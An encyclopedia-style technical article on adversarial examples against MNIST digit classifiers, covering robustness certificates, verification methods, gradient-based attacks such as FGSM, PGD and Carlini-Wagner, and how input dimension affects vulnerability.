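# Adversarial vulnerability of MNIST classifiers: why small digit networks are easy to fool and hard to certify

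## Digit images, small networks and what a certificate claims

MNIST contains 70,000 small greyscale images of handwritten digits, each labelled from 0 to 9. It has been a standard test for image classifiers since 1994. *Verification of Neural Networks* (2019) reports that some convolutional networks exceed 99.7 per cent accuracy on it and that the task is widely considered solved. Yet networks this accurate often misclassify an image after small, carefully chosen changes to its pixels. Researchers call the altered image an adversarial example if the change stays within a stated limit and makes the network's answer wrong.

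An attack searches for adversarial examples. Verification is the attempt to prove mathematically that none exists within the limit around a given image, and such a proof is called a certificate. Producing one can take a great deal of computation even for a network of a few hundred neurons. Much of the research on producing certificates has used MNIST.

### The dataset

The images come from a larger collection held by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which gathered digits from Census Bureau employees and high school students. *Cold Case* (Yadav and Bottou, 2019) reconstructs how the makers of MNIST turned these digits into a dataset. The makers mixed the two groups of writers, scaled each digit to fit a box of 20 by 20 pixels, and centred the box in a field of 28 by 28. Grey pixels along the edges of the strokes make the outlines less jagged. The training set has 60,000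 images. The test set originally had 60,000 as well, but its makers distributed only 10,000, and the rest were lost until Yadav and Bottou rebuilt them from the source collection. A variant of LeNet-5, an early convolutional network, misclassified about 0.8 per cent of the official test images and 1.08 per cent of the recovered ones, so a quarter-century of reuse has made error rates on the official test set only slightly too low.

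The order of the test images matters for verification. According to Yadav and Bottou, high school students wrote the first 5,001 digits and 48 Census employees wrote the other 4,999, which are much cleaner and add little to the total error. Verification is slow, so researchers often run it on a small sample. *Accelerating Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks Guided by Target Labels* (2020), for instance, uses the first 100 test images. Such a sample lies entirely in the harder half, so its results are not directly comparable with a percentage over all 10,000.

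### The networks

To a network, a digit is a list of 784 numbers, one per pixel (28 × 28). This count is the input dimension, d. The networks in question are mostly ReLU networks, which alternate two simple operations. A linear step takes weighted sums of the incoming numbers and adds a constant to each. Then the function ReLU(z) = max(0, z) replaces every negative result by zero and leaves the others alone. With two hidden layers, the whole computation for an image x is

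h₁ = ReLU(W₁x + b₁), h₂ = ReLU(W₂h₁ + b₂), s = W₃h₂ + b₃

where training has fixed the weights W and the constants b. The output s holds ten scores, one per digit, and the network's answer is the digit with the highest score. Between the points where some ReLU switches from zero to positive, the network is an ordinary linear function. Most methods of proof exploit this.

The networks in Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake's *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) span a range of sizes typical of the field. The smallest robustly trained network has two hidden layers of 200 neurons, which works out to 400 ReLUs and just under 200,000 weights. Another has a single hidden layer of 500 neurons. Both are fully connected, meaning that every neuron receives every output of the layer before it. A convolutional network instead slides small filters across the image, so many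 neurons share the same few weights. The smaller convolutional network in the study applies 16 filters at 14 × 14 positions, then 32 filters at 7 × 7 positions, and ends in a layer of 100 neurons, which gives 3,136 + 1,568 + 100 = 4,804 ReLUs. A larger one has 48,064. These networks are tiny by the standards of modern image recognition, but those trained to withstand the smallest pixel changes in the study misread only about 1 to 4 per cent of the unaltered test digits. Training to resist larger changes raised that error to as much as 26 per cent.

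### The budget and the allowed images

"A slight change" needs a definition before anyone can prove anything about it. The usual one rescales the pixels to run from 0 (blank paper) to 1 (full ink), picks a norm, which is a way of measuring the size of a change, and sets a largest permitted size ε, the perturbation budget. Two norms dominate the work on digits:

- The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single pixel. With a budget of ε, every pixel may move by up to ε, all 784 of them at once.
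- The ℓ2 norm is the square root of the summed squared changes, so the pixels have to share the budget. An ℓ2 budget of 1 is enough to turn one blank pixel into full ink, or to shift all 784 pixels by 1/28, about 0.036 each.

Changing every pixel by 0.1 gives a perturbation with an ℓ∞ size of 0.1 and an ℓ2 size of 0.1 × √784 = 2.8, so the same number means very different things in the two norms.

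The altered image must also be a valid image, so Tjeng and colleagues allow only perturbed inputs whose pixels all stay between 0 and 1. Under the ℓ∞ norm, pixel i can then take any value from max(0, xᵢ − ε) to min(1, xᵢ + ε), independently of the others, so a blank pixel can only get darker and a fully inked one can only get lighter.

MNIST stores each pixel as a whole number from 0 to 255, so ε = 0.1 allows each pixel to change by about 25 grey levels. Blank paper can turn 10 per cent grey and full ink can fade to 90 per cent, which leaves a contrast of at least 80 per cent. The digit looks slightly dirty. At ε = 0.3, the paper can reach 30 per cent grey and the ink can fade to 70 per cent, so the contrast can fall to 40 per cent. Half-grey pixels along the edge of a stroke can become nearly blank or nearly full. Anyone would notice a change of that size, and it is debatable whether the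 image always still shows the same digit. Both values of ε are much larger than the 2/255 and 8/255 (roughly 0.008 and 0.03) that Tjeng and colleagues used for CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs.

At ε = 0.1, the smaller of the two perturbation budgets for digits, each pixel can take at least 26 values, even counting only whole grey levels. A single digit image therefore has more than 10¹¹⁰⁰ allowed versions. That is too many to test one by one, so a claim about all of them requires a proof.

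### The margin and the certificate

The quantity to prove something about is the margin: the score of the true class minus the highest score of any other class. If t is the true class and x′ an allowed image,

m(x′) = sₜ(x′) − max sⱼ(x′), with the maximum over all j ≠ t.

Suppose a network gives a handwritten 7 a score of 9.1 for "7" and 6.4 for "1", the next-highest score (the numbers are invented). The margin is the difference, 2.7. If an allowed change to the image brings the scores to 5.0 and 5.6, the margin becomes −0.6, and the changed image is an adversarial example because the network classifies it as "1".

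A certificate is then the statement that the margin stays positive for every allowed image. In the survey *SoK*, Li, Xie and Li (2020) express this as a minimisation. For each of the nine wrong digits, they minimise the true digit's score minus the wrong digit's score over all allowed images, and the network is certifiably robust at x if all nine minima are above zero. Some studies reverse the sign or check only some of the wrong digits. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* (2018) maximises the lead of one randomly chosen wrong digit over the true one, which is enough to test a verification method but does not by itself certify the image against the other eight.

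Each certificate applies to one network, one image, one norm and one perturbation budget. *Verification of Neural Networks* describes this as a weakness of the whole formulation. Even a network with certificates for thousands of test digits has none for a newly written digit, so any claim about new digits has to rely on statistics.

### Bounds from two sides

The true robust accuracy is the share of test images for which the margin stays positive over the whole allowed set. Attacks and proofs each give only a bound on it. A successful attack shows that an image is not robust, because anyone can check the adversarial example by feeding it through the network. When an attack fails, an adversarial example may still exist where the search did not look. The share of images that survive an attack, called the accuracy under attack, is therefore an upper bound. A certificate proves that the margin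 stays positive over the whole allowed set, but an attempt to find one may fail on a robust image because the method is too crude or runs out of time. The share of images with a certificate, called the certified accuracy, is therefore a lower bound.

In a hypothetical test of 100 images, a verifier proves 90 safe and an attack breaks 6. The 6 include any images the network misclassified before the attack, since the perturbation budget also allows no change. The attack and the proof both fail on the other 4. Certified accuracy is therefore 90 per cent, accuracy under attack is 94 per cent, and the true robust accuracy is somewhere from 90 to 94 per cent. A better attack might lower the upper figure to 93, and a better verifier might raise the lower one to 92. If both methods work correctly, the lower figure can equal the upper one but never exceed it.

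In practice the gap can be anything from zero to very wide. At ε = 0.1 in the ℓ∞ norm, Tjeng and colleagues determined whether each of the 10,000 test images had an adversarial example for their network of 400 neurons, and obtained a robust accuracy of exactly 90.26 per cent. The estimate from a strong attack alone was 90.97 per cent, because the attack missed 71 images that do have adversarial examples. For the network of 500 neurons, they could only place the figure between 69.19 and 85.64 per cent, with 1,645 images undecided within the time limit. The second network is only slightly bigger than the first, so neuron count alone is a poor guide to how hard a network is to verify.

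### Sound and complete verifiers

A verifier is a program that tries to produce certificates. It is sound if it never declares an image safe when an adversarial example exists within the budget. It is complete if, given enough time, it always returns either a proof or an adversarial example. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, because a program that answers "unknown" to every question is sound. Li and colleagues describe the two properties in terms of errors. If a positive is a declaration of safety, soundness rules out false positives and completeness rules out false negatives, which are safe images that the verifier fails to certify.

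Incomplete verifiers typically compute a lower bound on the margin. If the bound is positive, the image is safe, but if it is negative, the result is inconclusive. This method is fast, but the bound is often far too low. Complete verifiers get the exact answer, but their running time can grow exponentially with the size of the network, so in practice they need a time limit. Tjeng and colleagues set a limit of 1,200 seconds per image and point out that a complete verifier with a time limit behaves like an incomplete one, except that more time produces more answers. *Mini-Batch Robustness Verification of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) still describes the field as a choice between slow verifiers and imprecise ones.

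A certified accuracy can be wrong even when the verification method is sound on paper, because programs have bugs and computers round their numbers, while the proofs mostly assume exact arithmetic. It is easy to check an adversarial example but harder to check a claim that none exists. The field's annual contest therefore penalizes wrong answers heavily. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* that a correct answer earned 10 points, a timeout earned none, and a wrong answer lost 150. If two tools disagreed, the one claiming a violation had to produce a valid adversarial example. Two sets of problems in the 2026 contest served only to catch unsound tools. One hid adversarial examples where standard attacks have trouble finding them, and the other encoded logic puzzles with known solutions as networks.

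### Why verification settled on an easy dataset

MNIST attracted verification researchers because it is easy to classify, although in ordinary classification that is a reason to move on to something harder. *Strong mixed-integer programming formulations for trained neural networks* explains that its experiments use MNIST because a network smaller than most image classifiers can reach near-perfect accuracy on it and still produce difficult optimisation problems. Photographs require larger networks for decent accuracy, which makes the optimisation harder still. With digits, a researcher could have an accurate network and some hope of an exact proof about it.

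*The Effects of Image Distribution and Task on Adversarial Robustness* (2021) compares the same three architectures on MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the MNIST networks were more robust at nearly every stage of training. But in *Towards the first adversarially robust neural network model on MNIST*, Schott, Rauber and colleagues (2018) described the dataset as "far from being solved" in terms of adversarial robustness.

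After that, habit and the need for comparison probably kept MNIST in use. When the verification competition began in 2020, all three of its categories included an MNIST problem, according to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023). A common dataset helps because verifiers are hard to rank in general. König, Bosman and colleagues compared them on MNIST and CIFAR-10 in *Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* and found no single best one.

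Verification research still uses MNIST networks. *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation* (2026) tests its new method on 344 robustness questions about fully connected MNIST networks. Ladner and colleagues use an MNIST classifier to explain what a verification problem is, and the 2026 contest included digit networks with seven layers of 250 neurons. These are now at the small end of the range, since the same contest also had a network with 138 million parameters that takes images of 150,528 input values. One benchmark's proposers considered many established problems too easy or too hard to tell modern verifiers apart, so they rewrote networks from earlier contests, including digit networks, into ones that compute the same outputs but are harder to verify.

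## How gradient attacks find a misread digit

Training a network and attacking it use the same kind of calculation. In training, a computer works out how a small change to each weight would alter the network's error on a known digit, then adjusts the weights to reduce that error. An attacker leaves the weights alone, works out how a small change to each pixel would alter the error, and adjusts the pixels to increase it. Researchers call this a white-box attack because it requires a full copy of the network, including its weights.

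The usual measure of error is the cross-entropy loss. The softmax function turns the ten scores into probabilities, pⱼ = exp(sⱼ) / Σ exp(sᵢ), and the loss is L = −log pₜ, where t is the true digit. The network classifies the image correctly whenever the loss is below log 2 (about 0.69), because the true digit then has more than half the probability, and incorrectly whenever the loss is above log 10 (about 2.3), because the true digit then has less than a tenth. The gradient g is the list of 784 slopes gᵢ = ∂L/∂xᵢ, one per pixel. One forward and one backward pass through the network compute all of them.

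### One step along the signs

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, derived the fast gradient sign method (FGSM) by treating the loss as linear near the image. For a perturbation δ,

L(x + δ) ≈ L(x) + g₁δ₁ + g₂δ₂ + … + g₇₈₄δ₇₈₄

Under an ℓ∞ budget, each δᵢ can take any value from −ε to ε regardless of the others, so the attacker can maximise the sum one term at a time. The largest possible value of gᵢδᵢ is ε|gᵢ|, which the pixel reaches by moving the full distance ε in the direction of its slope's sign. The best perturbation is therefore

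δ = ε · sign(g)

and it raises the approximate loss by ε(|g₁| + … + |g₇₈₄|) = ε‖g‖₁, the budget times the ℓ1 norm of the gradient. No other perturbation within the budget does better on the linear approximation.

An ℓ2 budget limits the total squared change across all pixels, so the best perturbation, δ = ε g/‖g‖₂, changes pixels more where the slopes are steeper. The gain is ε‖g‖₂. Both results are cases of one formula: for a budget in the ℓp norm, the first-order gain is ε‖g‖_q, where ℓq is the dual norm, with 1/p + 1/q = 1.

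The attacker then clips any pixel value outside the range from blank paper to full ink. The clipped image is still the best one under the linear approximation, because every pixel ends at one end of its permitted range. But the gain is smaller than ε‖g‖₁, because a blank pixel with a negative slope cannot be made any lighter.

If a classifier computes a single score from 784 pixels, each with a weight of +0.01 or −0.01, changing one pixel by ε = 0.1 moves the score by only 0.001. Changing every pixel by that amount in the worst direction moves the score by 784 × 0.001 = 0.784. If each pixel moved up or down at random, the score would typically move by about 0.028, or 1/28 as much. Clipping, which keeps pixels within their valid range, weakens the attack on a real digit. If every pixel were either blank or full and the attack had to push half of them outside that range, the score would move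 by only 0.392.

FGSM finds the worst perturbation exactly for logistic regression, which classifies a digit from a single weighted sum of its pixels. Goodfellow and colleagues trained such a model to tell 3s from 7s, and the attack raised its error rate from 1.6 to 99 per cent at ε = 0.25. With the same budget, a linear classifier for all ten digits misread 99.9 per cent of the attacked test images. A maxout network, whose neurons each output the largest of several weighted sums, misread 89.4 per cent and gave its wrong answers an average probability of 97.6 per cent. A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by about 64 grey levels, which is not subtle. Goodfellow and colleagues argued that this was reasonable because MNIST pixels are nearly all ink or no ink, and people read the altered digits without difficulty.

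### Many small steps

A ReLU network is linear only between the points where some neuron switches. A single large step can cross many such points, and the slopes may differ beyond each one. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes small steps instead and recomputes the gradient after each. In the ℓ∞ norm it runs as follows:

1. Start from a random image within the budget around the original.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss at the current image.
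3. Move every pixel by a small step α in the direction of its slope's sign.
4. Clip each pixel back to its permitted range.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 a fixed number of times. If the network still reads the digit correctly, begin again from another random image.

Suppose ε = 0.1, α = 0.04 and a pixel starts at 0.05, so that it may range from 0 to 0.15. If the slope stays positive, the pixel moves to 0.09, then 0.13, then 0.17, and clipping reduces it to 0.15. Clipping is the "projection" in the name. It replaces an image outside the permitted set with the nearest one inside. In the ℓ2 norm, the projection shortens any perturbation longer than ε to length ε.

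A comparison by Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, shows how much the extra steps matter. Their convolutional network read 99.5 per cent of MNIST test digits correctly. For each of 1,000 test images, they picked a wrong digit at random and looked for the smallest ε at which an attack could make the network give that answer. FGSM found a working ε for only 42 per cent of the images, while an iterated version found one for every image, with an average of 0.19. Producing any wrong digit is easier than producing a chosen one. When they counted only the easiest target for each image, FGSM succeeded every time but needed an average ε of 0.22, against 0.14 for the iterated attack.

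Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made PGD the standard test. On MNIST they used ε = 0.3 and 40 steps of 0.01. To test whether the random starting point matters, they ran the attack from 100,000 starts on each of several images. The runs ended at points far apart but with very similar losses. They conjectured from this that no attack relying only on gradients would find perturbations with much higher loss than PGD does.

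Restarts can help even when they reach similar losses, since a slightly higher loss can push the margin below zero. Mądry and colleagues trained a network on attacked images, and its accuracy under attack was 93.2 per cent after one run of 40 steps and 91.8 per cent after one run of 100. With 20 restarts of 100 steps each, it fell to 89.3 per cent. The network was the same throughout, so the first figure overstated its robustness by at least 3.9 percentage points.

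### Searching for the smallest change

FGSM and PGD limit the size of the change to the image and try to maximise the classifier's loss within that limit. An attacker can instead choose a particular wrong digit and look for the smallest change that produces it. *Intriguing properties of neural networks* (Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues, 2013), which introduced the term "adversarial examples", took this approach. It used the L-BFGS optimiser to minimise a weighted sum of the size of the change and the loss for the wrong digit, keeping pixels between 0 and 1, and varied the weighting to find the smallest change that worked.

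Their small fully connected networks used sigmoid neurons, which apply a smooth S-shaped function in place of ReLU. One with two layers of 100 neurons misread 1.64 per cent of the ordinary test digits. The attack reduced its accuracy on the training images to zero with an average root-mean-square change of 0.058 per pixel, or 0.058 × 28 = 1.6 in the ℓ2 norm. A network with two layers of 200 neurons needed an average ℓ2 change of 1.8. Random noise with a larger ℓ2 norm, 2.8, caused no errors in either network. A linear classifier whose weights they had forced to stay very small was the hardest to fool. It needed an average change of 3.9, but it misread 20 per cent of the digits before any attack.

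Carlini and Wagner's attack keeps the weighted sum and replaces most of the rest. For a target digit k, it minimises

‖x′ − x‖₂² + c · f(x′), where f(x′) = max(0, max sⱼ(x′) − sₖ(x′)), with the inner maximum over all j ≠ k

The term f measures how far the target class's score is below the highest score among the other classes. Once the target's score reaches that level, f is zero, and the attack only has to reduce the size of the change. Because f uses the raw scores instead of the softmax probabilities, its gradient does not vanish when the network is confident. The attack keeps pixels in range without clipping by writing each one as x′ᵢ = ½(tanh wᵢ + 1), which lies between 0 and 1 for every wᵢ, and searching over w.

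If the constant c is too small, the image stays near the original and the network still reads it correctly, but if c is too large, the search changes the image more than necessary. Carlini and Wagner therefore ran 20 rounds of binary search over c, with 10,000 optimisation steps in each, and used several random starting points near the original image. They also rounded the result to whole grey levels and, if rounding had undone the attack, adjusted individual pixels to restore it.

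The attack succeeded on every image. The average ℓ2 change was 1.36 for the easiest target digit, 1.76 for a random one and 2.60 for the hardest. Spread evenly over the image, a change of 1.36 is about 12 grey levels per pixel. DeepFool, an earlier attack that treats the network as linear and steps repeatedly towards the nearest class boundary, needed 2.11 on the same network. Measuring robustness with DeepFool alone would therefore have overestimated it by more than half. Even 1.36 is only an upper bound on the true minimum, because this attack can also stop at a local optimum.

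In another experiment, Carlini and Wagner started from an all-black image. For each of the ten digits, their attacks produced an altered version that the network classified as that digit. A person would not recognise a digit in any of them.

### Transfer to other networks

An attacker who doesn't have a network's weights can train a substitute, attack that, and try the resulting images on the target. Szegedy and colleagues tested this with networks that shared no training images. They split the 60,000 training digits into two halves, trained a network with two layers of 100 neurons on each, and made minimal adversarial examples from test digits. Of the examples that fooled the first network, only 5.9 per cent fooled the second. When they enlarged the perturbations from about 0.06 to 0.1 per pixel, the share rose to 43 per cent, against 2.7 per cent for random noise of that size. A minimal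 example lies only just across the first network's boundary, so a slightly different boundary is enough for the second network to classify it correctly. The direction of the change still carries over, which is why enlarging the change fools the second network more often.

Goodfellow and colleagues argued that adversarial examples fill broad regions. Szegedy and colleagues had suggested that they might sit in rare pockets scattered densely among ordinary images, as the rational numbers are among the reals. When Goodfellow's group moved an image steadily along the FGSM direction, the network's scores changed almost in straight lines and the wrong answer persisted over a wide range of ε. Isolated pockets would also make transfer hard to explain, since different networks would need to have them in the same places. Goodfellow's group instead attributed transfer to networks learning roughly the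 same linear classifier when trained on the same task. On images that fooled both a maxout network and a linear classifier, the two gave the same wrong digit 84.6 per cent of the time. The maxout network agreed with a far less linear model only 54.3 per cent of the time, which fits the explanation but leaves a good part of transfer unaccounted for.

An image that fools several substitute networks is more likely to fool the target too. *Attacking the Madry Defense Model with L₁-based Adversarial Examples* (2017) used this idea against the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues, building attacks from either one undefended network or three. Transfer attacks are still usually weaker than attacks that use the target's own gradients. In tests by Mądry and colleagues, their network was 95.7 per cent accurate against PGD images made on an independently trained copy and 89.3 per cent accurate against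 PGD images made with its own gradients.

### Why an attack can fail on a vulnerable network

Gradient attacks can fail even when adversarial examples exist, because the gradient may give them no useful direction. Researchers call this gradient masking. For example, multiplying all ten of a network's scores by 100 changes none of its answers, so its adversarial examples stay the same. But a margin of 5 between the true digit and the runner-up becomes 500, and softmax gives the runner-up a probability of about e⁻⁵⁰⁰, or 10⁻²¹⁷. In 32-bit arithmetic this rounds to zero. The true digit's probability becomes exactly 1, the gradient of the loss becomes exactly 0, and neither FGSM nor PGD has a direction to follow.

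Defensive distillation, a well-known defence, worked in just this way. It trains a second network on the softened probabilities of a first, dividing all scores by a "temperature" during training but not afterwards. In Carlini and Wagner's replication, a temperature of 100 raised the average total size of the ten scores from 5.8 to 482. The defence's inventors had reported that it cut the success rate of attacks on MNIST from 91 to 0.5 per cent. In *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2016) shrank the scores back before computing gradients and made two other small changes to an existing attack, which then reached the target digit on 96.4 per cent of images. Their ℓ2 attack, which avoids softmax, succeeded on all images with an average change of 2.2 for a random target, compared with 1.76 without the defence. Shrinking the scores did not make FGSM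 effective, and they said they could not explain why.

Rounding the pixels before classification also masks gradients, because the slope of the rounding step is zero almost everywhere. An attacker can get around this by rounding as usual on the forward pass and treating the rounding as a smooth function on the backward pass. *Predicting Adversarial Examples with High Confidence* (2018) notes that this is essentially the trick long used to train networks with rounded weights. Training on FGSM images can mask gradients too. The survey *Adversarial Examples* (2017) describes networks trained this way that withstood white-box attacks better than black-box attacks. This is a warning sign, because an attacker who knows the weights should do at least as well as one who does not. Adding a random step before the gradient step exposed the weakness.

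Mądry and colleagues described a simpler way to check whether an attack is strong enough. An attacker who may change every pixel by more than 0.5 can turn any image uniform grey, which no classifier can read. They cited an earlier defence with a reported accuracy of 70 per cent at ε = 0.7, so the attack used to test it must have been too weak.

Even with useful gradients, the settings can be wrong. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found that PGD with a fixed step size soon stops making progress, so a large number of steps is no proof of a strong attack. Their alternative, AutoAttack, runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts an image as broken if any of them succeeds:

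- Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss starts with a step of 2ε. At set checkpoints it halves the step and returns to the best image so far if fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if progress has stalled.
- Auto-PGD also runs on a loss that multiplying the scores cannot flatten. In its basic form this loss is minus the margin, divided by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores. AutoAttack uses a variant that aims at each wrong digit in turn.
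- FAB looks for the smallest change that crosses the boundary to another class.
- Square Attack makes random changes and keeps those that help. It needs the network's scores but no gradients.

Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on nine defended MNIST networks at ε = 0.3 and measured a lower accuracy than published for every one. One network's accuracy fell from a reported 64.25 per cent to zero. Auto-PGD on the cross-entropy loss lowered it to 30.5 per cent, and the scale-free loss accounted for the rest of the drop. The accuracy of the network from Mądry and colleagues fell only from 89.62 to 88.50 per cent.

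Square Attack was the strongest of AutoAttack's four attacks on eight of the nine networks and tied for strongest on the other. Its random search found misread digits that the gradient methods had missed, but this does not refute the conjecture about PGD, which covered only attacks that use gradients. One network had a certified accuracy of 93.32 per cent and an accuracy of 93.96 per cent under AutoAttack, so all four attacks can have missed adversarial examples for at most 0.64 per cent of the test images.

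Decision-based attacks need even less information than Square Attack, because they use only the network's final answer. A typical one starts from an image that the network already misreads and moves it towards the original image while the answer stays wrong. Flat slopes and inflated scores don't affect it, but it needs many queries. Schott and colleagues tested their own MNIST model with gradient, score-based, transfer and decision-based attacks, including a new decision-based attack they devised to change as few pixels as possible. Even a broad set of attacks can miss adversarial examples that an exact search would find.

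### Undefended digit networks in 2026

Ordinary training still produces digit networks that these attacks defeat. Hummel, Skabo and Abusaqer (2026), in *Evasion Attacks*, trained a small convolutional network for two passes through the training set and attacked it on the 10,000 test digits. It had no defence. Its accuracy under ℓ∞ attack was:

| ε | 0 | 0.02 | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
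| FGSM (%) | 98.63 | 97.67 | 95.03 | 84.62 | 60.20 | 27.89 | 1.72 |
| PGD, 20 steps of 0.01 (%) | 98.63 | 97.58 | 93.90 | 75.14 | 32.47 | 6.02 | 0.41 |

At ε = 0.02, FGSM and PGD are almost equally effective, as expected when the linear approximation is good. By ε = 0.15, PGD fools the network on far more images. The collapse in accuracy between 0.1 and 0.2 also fits Carlini and Wagner's finding, on a different network, that their ℓ∞ attack needed an average change of 0.13 to produce the easiest wrong digit. Mądry and colleagues' undefended network classified 99.2 per cent of clean digits correctly but only 6.4 per cent under FGSM at ε = 0.3, so undefended networks remain about as vulnerable as they were then.

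This was an educational study of a single network, and its PGD attack is weak at the larger budgets. Twenty steps of 0.01 can move a pixel by at most 0.2, while the permitted range at ε = 0.3 can be 0.6 wide. A pixel that starts near the wrong end of its range may never reach the other end. The accuracies reported under PGD above ε = 0.1 may therefore be too high, though accuracy at ε = 0.3 is already so low that any overestimate there is small.

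Hummel and colleagues also rounded the attacked images to 16 grey levels before classification, which raised accuracy at ε = 0.15 from 32.47 to 46.56 per cent. They had made those images against the network without rounding, and they caution that such a defence may not hold up under stronger tests. An attacker who knew about the rounding could allow for it. *Rectifying Adversarial Sample with Low Entropy Prior for Test-Time Defense* (2025) keeps the old budget of 0.3 and the 40 PGD steps of 0.01 in its MNIST tests, but adds AutoAttack and attacks designed with full knowledge of its own defence.

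## How the number of pixels affects vulnerability

To a first approximation, the fast gradient sign method raises a network's loss by ε‖g‖₁, a sum with one term for every pixel. Larger images add more terms, so one would expect networks that take them as input to be easier to fool. Researchers disagree about why. Some blame the classifier, because the usual ways of initializing and training weights make ‖g‖₁ grow with the input dimension d. Others blame high-dimensional geometry, in which almost every point of a region can lie close to the region's edge. The distinction matters because better training could fix a problem with the classifier but not a geometric limit, which would apply to every possible classifier.

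### The √d law

Goodfellow and colleagues used their linear model to predict that the damage at a fixed ε grows in proportion to d, which holds if the weights keep their typical size. In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension* (2019), Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues argued that the damage grows more slowly than this, because the weights shrink as images grow. Before training, the weights are random, with a variance inversely proportional to the number of inputs, which keeps a neuron's typical output the same size however many inputs it has.

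Take one neuron that adds up d pixels, with weights from a bell curve of mean 0 and variance 1/d. The slope for each pixel is its weight, and the average size of a weight is about 0.8/√d. Therefore

‖g‖₁ ≈ d × 0.8/√d = 0.8√d

and the damage at a fixed ε grows as √d. For a digit image, ‖g‖₁ is about 22, so a budget of 0.1 can move the output by 2.2. With 56 × 56 pixels, four times as many, the same budget could move it by 4.5. If the weights had kept their size, the movement would have quadrupled.

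Deep networks follow the same rule. The slope of a score with respect to a pixel is a sum over paths that run from the pixel through one neuron per hidden layer to the score. Each path contributes the product of its weights, or zero if any ReLU along it is off. A digit network with two hidden layers of 200 neurons has 200 × 200 = 40,000 paths from each pixel to each score. Because the weights are independent and average zero, the cross terms in the squared slope cancel on average, leaving the squares of the 40,000 products. The weights have twice the variance of the single neuron's, to make up for the half of the neurons that ReLU switches off, so each square averages 1/(784 × 200 × 200) and the total is 1/784. The widths of the hidden layers cancel, so a typical slope is 1/√d at any depth or width. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved the same for convolutional networks, apart from small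 effects at the image's edges.

The damage also grows as √d for every norm, provided that the budget allows the same change per pixel. The ℓ2 norm of a score's slopes stays constant as d grows, so a fixed ℓ2 budget does no more damage to a larger image. But when four times as many pixels share that budget, each changes by only half as much. Keeping the change per pixel constant requires an ℓ2 budget that grows as √d, which makes the damage grow at the same rate.

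The proof covers networks before training, when the weights are random and independent. It also concerns slopes, which become steeper if all ten scores are multiplied by a constant greater than 1, even though no answer changes. Experiments are therefore needed to show whether trained networks follow the law.

### What training does to the law

Simon-Gabriel and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 photographs from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels. At each size they trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters and a very similar structure. Ordinary accuracy was the same at all four sizes. After training, ‖g‖₁ on test images still grew in proportion to √d. PGD also changed the networks' answers on a greater share of the images as image size increased, even though it could change each pixel by at most 0.08 per cent of the pixel range, about a fifth of a grey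 level.

As adversarial training on images attacked with PGD became stronger, the growth of vulnerability with d flattened and finally disappeared, though ordinary accuracy began to fall at about the same point. The adversarially trained networks had nearly the same trade-off between accuracy and vulnerability at every image size, as if they had first shrunk the images back to 32 pixels a side.

Copying each pixel into a block adds no information, and a network could undo it by averaging each block, but ordinary training does not find this solution. All the pixels in a block have the same value in every training image, so in a fully connected network, gradient descent changes their weights into a given neuron by the same amount. The random initial differences between those weights remain after training, unless a separate penalty on large weights shrinks them. These differences have no effect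 on ordinary images, but an attacker can exploit them by brightening some pixels in a block and darkening others.

The networks trained on photographs also seemed to keep some of their initial behaviour. As training went on, their slopes on the training images shrank and stopped depending on d, while their slopes on test images grew and still scaled as √d. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues suggest that a network tends to recover its initial slopes away from the training images. Training beyond the point where the test loss was lowest improved accuracy a little but made the networks considerably more vulnerable.

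If the random weights cause the vulnerability, replacing some of them should reduce it. An average-pooling layer gives each of its k inputs a fixed weight of 1/k, much smaller than the usual 1/√k. Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved that such layers reduce the slopes before training. On CIFAR-10, networks with average pooling were more robust than networks that shrank the image in other ways, and had almost the same accuracy. The improvement was smaller than the theory predicted because training raised the slopes to about ten times their initial size. The law therefore describes networks well before training, but training can move them away from it in either direction.

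### Why random noise rarely causes errors

Adding pixels widens the gap between the effects of an attack and of random noise, because the effects of single pixels add up in an attack but mostly cancel in noise. For the neuron with weights of variance 1/d, random noise shifts the output by about ε regardless of image size, while an attack shifts it by 0.8ε√d.

*How Adversarial Attacks Can Disrupt Seemingly Stable Accurate Classifiers* (Sutton, Zhou and colleagues, 2023) proves that when an image lies near a flat boundary between two classes, noise drawn uniformly from a ball around the image has an exponentially small chance, in d, of crossing the boundary. The paper also tests trained networks on Fashion-MNIST, a set of 28 × 28 images of clothing, with a separate network for each pair of classes. About half of the test images had an adversarial example. For each of these images, the researchers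 drew 2,000 random perturbations from a ball around it whose radius was a multiple of the ℓ2 size of the smallest successful attack. The table gives the share of images that the network misread under at least one perturbation (the median over class pairs), alongside the chance that a single perturbation would cause a misreading if the boundary were flat.

| Radius of the noise, relative to the attack | Chance per try, flat boundary, d = 784 | Images misread in 2,000 tries (%) |
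|---|---|---|
| 2 times | below 10⁻⁵⁰ | 0.09 |
| 5 times | about 1 in 130 million | 13.35 |
| 10 times | about 1 in 400 | 57.43 |

If the boundary were flat, noise five times the size of the attack would almost never cause an error in 2,000 tries, but it caused at least one for 13 per cent of the images. Noise ten times the size would cause an error for nearly every image, but it caused none for 43 per cent. Real boundaries probably bend over these distances, and the attack may also have missed smaller perturbations. Still, noise twice as large as a successful attack caused almost no errors. On ImageNet photographs, which have 150,528 input values, even noise ten times as large as the attack caused errors on only 2.5 per cent of the vulnerable images for one network and 1.4 per cent for another.

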